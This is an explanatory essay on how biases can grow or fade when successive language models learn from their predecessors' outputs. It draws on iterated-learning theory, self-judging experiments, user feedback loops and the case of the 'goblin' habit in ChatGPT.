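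Another experiment imitated the selection step in self-rewarding, a method in which a model trains on the answers it scores highest. The more candidates the model could choose from, the more it overrated the one it chose. LLaMA-2-7B's self-bias rose from 8.8 with one candidate to 20.9 with 32.

These increases can occur without any preference for the model's own style. The highest-scoring candidate is often one whose quality the judge happened to overestimate, so even an impartial but unreliable judge will overrate its winners, and more so when there are more candidates. A further test by Xu and colleagues is better evidence of a stylistic preference. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini reword translations by a different system. The rewording lowered the quality, but the models rated the reworded versions higher.

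Feedback from an external program reduced self-bias and actually improved the translations. But the program had access to a correct translation, and developers seldom have correct answers for the tasks that matter most to them. Model size also helped, as self-bias levelled off after five rounds in the largest LLaMA-2 model but kept growing in the two smaller ones.

The models in this study revised text without any update to their weights, so the study shows how self-judging distorts the data but doesn't test how that data affects a model trained on it. All six models are now old. Later results are more favourable. Roe and colleagues cite two papers from 2026 in which training a model on its own outputs improved their quality under certain conditions. In the LLaMA-2 and Mistral chains on regular verbs, filtering with a judge from a different model family worked about as well as using a related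 one. A judge's accuracy may therefore matter more than whether it shares a family with the writer.

### When users' preferences move too

Human judges may not provide a fixed standard, because people who use a model every day may come to like what it does, and their ratings then carry its traits back into training. Suppose users prefer compliments in 60 per cent of replies and the model gives them in 80 per cent. Each new model moves halfway towards what users prefer, while users move a tenth of the way towards what the model does. The two meet at about 63 per cent, so users who merely get used to a trait will preserve some of it. For the trait to keep growing, users would have to want slightly more of it than they currently get.

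*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) analyses this kind of loop for beliefs. One language model and N − 1 users all estimate the same unknown quantity, and each keeps making noisy measurements of it. The users also learn from the model's estimate, and the model learns from theirs. Users treat the model as an independent source even though its estimate already includes theirs, so they count the same evidence twice.

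Let λ₁ be the weight the model gives to each user's stated confidence, and λ₂ the weight each user gives to the model's. Confidence that passes from the model to the users and back again returns multiplied by

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

If this product is below 1, the recycled confidence shrinks toward zero and the estimates converge on the truth. If it is above 1, the recycled confidence grows exponentially, while new measurements add confidence only at a steady rate, so early errors outweigh all later evidence. With 100 users, the product exceeds 1 whenever both weights exceed 0.1.

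Qiu and colleagues prove that such a group's final estimate will never exactly equal the truth, and conclude that the group will certainly settle on a false belief. But the estimate may be very close to the truth if many people's early measurements went into it. The threshold also assumes that people's trust doesn't fall as the group grows, though the researchers acknowledge that it tends to. The group's growing confidence is more worrying, because it would make the group slow to correct a mistake. The model's starting bias plays no special role here, because the loop entrenches whatever errors come early.

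They also simulated the loop with 100 copies of GPT-4.1-Nano as users and another copy as a trusted authority. The users stated opinions on topics from a Reddit debating forum, the authority summarised them, and the users revised their views after reading the summary. In one run, opinions about Ruth Bader Ginsburg's legacy began in two camps and ended almost identical after 200 rounds. It is hard to tell how much of this convergence the feedback caused, because the researchers told the agents how far to trust the authority, and copies of one model might converge on its preferred opinion anyway.

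The evidence from real people comes from WildChat, a collection of conversations with GPT models. The range of concepts in users' messages dropped suddenly after the release of new GPT versions and stayed lower. In some cases, however, diversity increased over time, which the researchers suggest may reflect people finding more uses for the models. A new version can also change who uses a model and for what, so a narrower range of messages doesn't necessarily mean a narrower range of beliefs. The link between releases and diversity is suggestive, but it doesn't establish the whole feedback loop between models and users.

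### A habit that outlived its reward

The spread of "goblin" through ChatGPT's answers is so far the clearest documented case of selection and recycled outputs together amplifying a bias in a deployed model. OpenAI describes a loop in which the Nerdy reward made the word more common, and training on the resulting answers then made it more common still. The company also found that the model overused "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon", but that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

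The warm-and-plain calculation explains how a reward for playfulness could make a model mention goblins more often without targeting them. The company applied the reward over and over, so a slight advantage for answers containing the word was enough. Nobody chose the trait, and at first only a few users and employees noticed it.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4's answers. The company also removed the reward from training and filtered out training data that contained the creature words. But GPT-5.5's training had begun before anyone found the cause, so the old reward, as well as the recycled answers, may have passed on the habit. For GPT-5.5 in Codex, its coding tool, OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt telling the model to avoid goblins. Such an instruction suppresses the habit in the answers but leaves it in the weights,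 so a successor trained from those weights could inherit it.

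## Where the comparison with repeated learning fails

The mathematics of iterated learning describes a chain in which every learner has the same prior, learns only from a single teacher's data, and knows how that teacher turns a hypothesis into data. Training a new language model meets none of these conditions exactly. Some of the differences mainly change how fast a bias grows or fades, while others change the level at which it settles.

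### Several teachers

A new model usually learns from the outputs of many earlier models, mixed with the writing of many people. Smith and colleagues simulated a simple case of this with the Beta model of plural markers. Each generation had two, five or ten learners. Each learner produced six markers for each of three nouns, and everyone in the next generation saw the pooled markers. For comparison, learners in single-person chains saw their predecessor's six markers for each noun repeated two, five or ten times, so the amount of data was the same.

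Pooling slowed the loss of variation. With ten learners per generation, the chains roughly kept their original mixture of markers for all five generations. In chains with one learner per generation, each learner exaggerates the previous learner's accidental preferences for one marker with a particular noun. These preferences largely cancel out when several learners are pooled.

By the model's equations, about 93 per cent of the expected variation in each noun's marker is left after five generations with ten learners, compared with 39 per cent with one. Smith and colleagues conclude that a population's language can hide even a strong bias in its members. This is true over five generations, but the same equations suggest that having ten learners largely delays the bias's effect. The ten-learner chains would take about 20 generations to fall halfway to their long-run level, which is about 54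 per cent of their original variation. Usage that followed the prior would have about 38 per cent.

The human experiment included ten chains with two people in each generation, 100 people in all. In half of these chains, pictures of two aliens showed which of the two predecessors had produced each sentence, and participants then had to write as one of the aliens. A learner who copied only that alien would in effect belong to a single-person chain, and in the simulations such learners quickly developed predictable habits. In the experiment, the pictures made no difference. Participants seemed to treat both aliens as one source, perhaps because they had not been told in advance that they would have to write as one of them. Language models may separate their sources better, since predicting a text well often requires inferring who wrote it, although web pages are seldom labeled with the model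 that wrote them.

Pooling cancels only errors that differ between teachers. The learners in this model expected consistent usage but had no preference for either marker. If they had all preferred "fip", pooling would have kept that preference, because the average of ten rates that are each two points too high is also two points too high. So if models from different companies share a bias towards praise, mixing their outputs reduces drift but does not weaken the bias.

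Learning from several teachers can also exaggerate a bias. This happened among Smith's samplers, who each had to adopt one of two languages. If both languages start out equally common and the prior for one is 0.6, that language's share of the population settles at 82 per cent when each learner hears two utterances and at 98 per cent when each hears three. More data strengthen the exaggeration here, whereas in chains of MAP learners more data usually weaken it.

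The two models give different results because their learners form different kinds of hypothesis. One learner estimates a rate, so it can represent a mixed population, while the other must choose a single language. Language models can represent mixtures, so the slower change in the 2017 model is probably the better guide to a habit such as how often to praise a draft. The exaggeration in the other model is more relevant when a language model treats all its data as evidence about a single kind of assistant.

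### Learners with different priors

Developers change the architecture and the pretraining text between releases, so successive models do not share a prior. In *When extremists win*, Navarro, Perfors and colleagues (2018) simulated chains of learners with different priors. Most had a flat prior, but 5 per cent strongly expected speakers to follow a certain grammatical rule. On average, the learners initially expected speakers to follow the rule about 52 per cent of the time, but when learners sampled from their posteriors, the chain ended up following it almost 80 per cent of the time.

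The number of imaginary observations in each prior explains this. A flat prior is equivalent to two, one for each outcome, while the extreme prior is equivalent to 101, of which 100 follow the rule. So the extreme learners make up a twentieth of the chain but contribute almost three quarters of its imaginary observations. When every learner sees plenty of data, each one influences the chain roughly in proportion to the number in its prior. Passing on more data therefore gives the extreme learners more influence. By the model's equations, speakers follow the rule 61 per cent of the time if each learner sees ten examples and 78 per cent with 100 examples, approaching 86 per cent as the number of examples keeps growing.

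With MAP learners, the same 5 per cent minority led to almost complete adoption of the rule by the hundredth generation. A MAP learner with a flat prior copies the rate it sees, so nothing counteracts the minority's bias towards the rule.

Strong priors shift the average only if equally strong opposing priors don't balance them. Ferdinand and Zuidema (2009), in *Thomas' theorem meets Bayes' rule*, had also studied mixed chains but found no systematic distortion. Navarro and colleagues think this is because the learners in that study happened to have equally strong opposing biases.

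Navarro and colleagues also tested the idea on 320 people, who had to guess the winner of the 2016 Australian election after a friend who had been drinking recommended one of four politicians. American participants took the advice 60 per cent of the time. Students in Sydney mostly chose Malcolm Turnbull, the leader of one of the two main parties, whatever the friend recommended. The researchers then assembled these answers into chains. Each answer became the advice for the next person in the chain, who was chosen at random from the participants who had been given that advice. Australians needed to make up only 10 to 20 per cent of a chain for Turnbull to become its most common answer.

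The all-American chains show that inferring people's priors from chains can be misleading. Their most common answer, at 42 per cent, was Gordon Brown, a former British prime minister. Other Americans gave Brown a probability of only 23 per cent when asked directly. In chains that were nine tenths Australian, the Americans chose Turnbull 47 per cent of the time. The stubborn participants in this case were also better informed, so their influence improved the answers, but the mathematics does not guarantee this.

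When a person and a model develop a shared vocabulary, the model may adapt more than the person does. In *Shaping Shared Languages*, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) had pairs of players learn made-up names for pictures and then use them in a guessing game. Fifteen pairs consisted of two people, and fifteen of a person and Llama 3 70B, which learned from examples in its prompt. The mixed pairs' vocabularies resembled those of two people more than those of two copies of the model. The model-only vocabularies were less varied and more often used one name for several pictures. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that the model adapted to strong human preferences. Smith and colleagues describe a similar asymmetry between people. In conversation, speakers who vary between two forms move towards a partner who always uses one, but the consistent partner tends not to move towards them.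 In both cases the partners interact directly, and in the guessing game they also need to understand each other. A model trained on a fixed set of outputs doesn't interact with the model that produced them, and the two don't need to understand each other.

Sometimes a stronger model learns from a weaker one. Ren and colleagues think their theory may still partly cover this case if both models trained on similar text. The outcome depends on how much evidence it takes to change the stronger model's habits. Suppose it learns from 1,000 of the weaker model's replies. If its prior also counts as 1,000 replies, it moves half of the way from its prior rate to the weaker model's rate. If its prior counts as 4,000, it moves only a fifth of the way, so the weaker model's habits would fade quickly and the stronger model's own biases would replace them. But if stronger models learn more readily from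 small samples, they would copy a weaker teacher's habits more closely.

A lineage of releases also differs from the mixed chains in these simulations, which always draw each learner at random from the same population. When a developer abandons an old architecture, that architecture's prior does not come back. The mixed chains better describe several companies whose models keep learning from one another's outputs.

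### Fresh data from outside the chain

New human writing enters almost every large training set, and this changes the theory's prediction more than anything discussed so far. In the two-language example, let a share f of all observations come from an outside source that always speaks the second language, with the usual rate of mistakes. The rest come from the previous learner. As before, the first language has prior α, and a sampler behaves as if it ignored its teacher with probability k. It adopts the first language with probability αk after hearing the second, and with probability αk + (1 − k) after hearing the first. If x is the first language's long-run share, then

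x = αk + (1 − f)(1 − k)x

x = αk / [1 − (1 − f)(1 − k)]

The same reasoning for MAP learners gives

x = [s + (1 − s)ε] / [1 − (1 − f)(1 − s)(1 − 2ε)]

With α = 0.6, s = 0.5 and ε = 0.05, the long-run share of the first language is:

| Observations from outside | Samplers | MAP learners |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 95% |
| 10% | 56% | 88% |
| 50% | 45% | 68% |
| 90% | 37% | 55% |
| All | 36% | 53% |

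With an outside source, samplers no longer return to their prior, and MAP learners exaggerate it much less. Even when the source supplies all the data, it does not eliminate the first language, because each learner sees only one object and half of the objects carry no information. Clearer data bring it close to doing so. If the languages agree on just 1 per cent of objects and speakers make one mistake in a thousand, an outside source that supplies half of the observations cuts the first language's share to about 2 per cent for both kinds of learner, compared with 60 per cent for samplers and 92 per cent for MAP learners without the source. In an isolated chain of samplers, data quality affects only the speed of change, but once some data come from outside, it largely determines the outcome.

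The same is true of the assistants whose prior favours a 60 per cent rate of compliments and counts as much as 1,000 replies. Suppose that people open with a compliment 50 per cent of the time and write half of the replies in each generation's training set. The assistants then settle at 57 per cent with 1,000 replies per generation, and at 50.2 per cent with 100,000. The larger dataset keeps them close to the human rate, whereas in a closed chain it would only have slowed their return to 60 per cent.

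New human text also limits a bias in how models write. In the earlier example, each model learned the rate of compliments in its data exactly but then closed a tenth of the gap between that rate and 100 per cent, so the rate rose towards 100 per cent over successive models. If people write half of every new training set, the rate levels off at 55 per cent in the data and 59 per cent in the models' own writing. A constant share of new human text stops the bias from growing further, as long as the people who write it have not picked up the models' habits. Keeping old data only delays the growth.

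Information can also enter the chain through the things that learners talk about. Griffiths and Kalish assumed that a language carries no expectations about which objects or events are common, so seeing the world tells a learner nothing about the language. Perfors and Navarro (2011), in *Language evolution is shaped by the structure of the world*, dropped this assumption. If x stands for the events a learner sees and Q(x) for how often they occur, the chain settles at approximately

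π(h) = Σ P(h | x) × Q(x), summed over all possible x

A chain of samplers settles on the prior after the learner has updated it on the events, averaged over what different learners might see. The derivation assumes that each learner's sample of events is representative. Suppose one language has words for sizes and a prior of 0.6, and another has words for colours and a prior of 0.4. If the objects around the learners fall into clear colour groups, and seeing them makes the colour language four times as plausible, the probability of the size language drops to 0.6/(0.6 + 4 × 0.4), or about 0.27. The chain would settle there instead of at 0.6.

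In their experiment, people learned names for 36 squares that differed in size and brightness. For some chains the sizes fell into two distinct groups, for others the shades did, and for a third set both varied evenly. Each chain had 20 people and began with random names. By the end, the names divided the squares by size in the first condition and by shade in the second. Agreement with the expected division was about 0.7 in both conditions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and agreement with the other division was close to 0. In the third condition, the names matched neither division.

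There were only two chains per condition, and the result has another possible explanation. Two groups of squares that look clearly different are easier to tell apart and remember, so changing the squares may have affected what was easy to learn without giving participants evidence about the language. In either case, the outcome depended on something other than participants' existing biases.

Language models have this kind of anchor for only some outputs. Running a program shows whether it works, and a false claim about chemistry conflicts with much other text. Much less outside the chain determines how warmly an assistant should greet a user. The theory of closed chains therefore fits habits of style better than it fits factual beliefs.

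### Wrong assumptions about the source

Samplers return to their prior only if they are right about how their data were produced. Navarro and colleagues illustrate the effect of a mistake with the example of a jury taking a straw poll. Each juror can read the previous juror's vote from the marks on a notepad. The jurors have all heard the same evidence, and from it they assign a probability of 0.6 that the plaintiff should win. But each treats the previous vote as independent evidence that is right nine times in ten, even though the previous juror heard the same trial. Each juror votes by sampling from the resulting posterior.

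A juror who sees a vote for the defendant votes for the plaintiff with probability 0.14, and one who sees a vote for the plaintiff votes for the defendant with probability 0.07. The share of votes for the plaintiff therefore settles at 0.14/(0.14 + 0.07), or about 67 per cent. The most common result in the simulated juries was a unanimous vote for the plaintiff. With these probabilities, about 35 per cent of 12-member juries would be unanimous for either side, compared with about 0.2 per cent if the jurors voted independently. The jury as a whole became overconfident even though each juror had too little confidence in their own view.

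The same numbers apply to the warm and plain assistants if they write at a temperature near zero. A warm assistant then always opens with a compliment and a plain one never does, but the successor treats the reply as an ordinary sample, in which each assistant would follow its style only nine times in ten. With a prior of 0.6 for warm, the chain is warm 67 per cent of the time instead of 60. If each assistant passes on more replies, the share rises towards 69 per cent, where the odds in favour of warm are 1.5² to 1, the square of the prior odds, as if the prior had been counted twice. Low temperature exaggerates a weak bias only moderately in learners of this kind, and much more in learners that copy rates.

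Learners could in principle allow for such distortions. If a filter removes some replies without compliments, a learner that knows about the filter will treat their scarcity as weaker evidence for the warm style. Samplers that make this correction return to their prior. Ordinary language-model training does not make it. A model is rewarded for predicting its training text, however that text was selected, so the effects of filters and temperature pass into the next model.

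### A prior that moves

The theory treats the prior as fixed, but a new model's pretraining text already includes outputs from its predecessors. Visokay and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of sampled web pages contain text written or edited by language models, which suggests that this effect is no longer small.

Suppose the first model shows a trait 90 per cent of the time, while the shared prior puts it at 60 per cent and carries as much weight as 1,000 replies. Before each new generation trains on its predecessor's replies, its prior moves a tenth of the way towards the predecessor's rate. The tenth is illustrative, since nobody has measured this figure. With 1,000 replies per generation, the trait and the prior meet at about 65 per cent, so the trait stays about 5 points above the original prior permanently. With 100,000 replies per generation, they meet at about 88 per cent,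 because the trait fades so slowly that the prior nearly catches up before the trait has fallen far.

A prior that moves with the models also stops limiting other biases. For the assistants that close a tenth of the gap to 100 per cent when they write, a fixed prior of 60 per cent would hold the rate of compliments in the training data at 67 per cent, given 1,000 replies per generation. If the prior rises with the models, the rate keeps rising towards 100 per cent.

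The same outputs may count twice, in pretraining and again in fine-tuning, much as the jurors count the trial evidence twice. A developer cannot easily correct for this without knowing which pretraining pages came from earlier models.

### Too few generations

Many of the theory's sharpest results concern very long chains, but a commercial model may have only a handful of predecessors that were trained in a comparable way. Over so few generations, whether learners sample or maximise can make almost no visible difference. For example, a chain might start with the second of the two languages that agree on 1 per cent of objects, with one mistake in a thousand. After ten generations, samplers speak the first language about 8 per cent of the time and MAP learners about 10 per cent. They approach their limits of 60 and 92 per cent only much later.

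A developer would probably replace the architecture, the data and the filters several times before a chain of models came near its limit, and each change would give the chain a new limit. For models in use today, the direction and size of the change per generation therefore matter more than the limit. Even a harmful habit that grows slowly, by two points per release, may become a problem well before it reaches its limit.

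### How much of the theory survives

Ren and colleagues anticipated several of these objections. They acknowledge that real filters rarely accept or reject a hypothesis outright, that successive models may differ, and that training does not follow Bayes' rule exactly. But they argue that the general trends remain, especially the growth of biases and the need for a good selection step. They say their theory requires only that successive models be biased in a similar direction, and they report the same pattern in chains that combined GPT-3.5 with Claude 3. They also argue that every common fine-tuning method makes a predecessor's outputs more probable, roughly as a Bayesian update would.

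Making a predecessor's outputs more probable explains why traits persist, but not why they would grow. A learner that copies its data perfectly also makes those data more probable, yet on average it leaves the traits unchanged. For a bias to grow, the learning, the writing or the selection must repeatedly shift the models in the same direction, by enough to outweigh any fresh data. Ren and colleagues' argument about selection is stronger, because filtering the outputs shifts later models whether or not they learn in a Bayesian way.

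The broader idea that learners' biases shape a chain does not depend on Bayes' rule. Navarro and colleagues simulated learners that had no explicit prior and sorted eight items on a line into two categories. Each learner saw the labels of four items and labeled the others by their similarity to those four. When perceived similarity fell steeply with distance, the chains ended with each category in one unbroken block. When it fell slowly, the categories were barely more orderly than chance. Carcassi and colleagues' neural networks, which developed orderly quantifiers, are another example.

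The mixed chains in the sorting task show that the broad idea predicts few of the details. When learners with steep and shallow similarity shared a chain, the average orderliness of the categories hardly changed. But the learners had also differed in how evenly they divided items between categories, and that difference almost disappeared. Navarro and colleagues write that it was not at all obvious beforehand which bias the mixing would distort.

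So the defence supports a weaker conclusion than Ren and colleagues claim. A bias too small to notice in one model can still become large over several generations, so developers have good reason to test for it. But they cannot predict from the theory alone whether a particular habit will grow, or at what level it will stop. They could measure this by training separate copies of a model on data that show the habit 30, 60 or 90 per cent of the time, with the usual filters and share of human text, and recording whether each copy shows it more or less often than its training data. If the habit becomes more common in the copies trained at 30 and 60 per cent and less common in the one trained at 90, it is heading for a level between 60 and 90 per cent under those conditions, whatever the model's prior.
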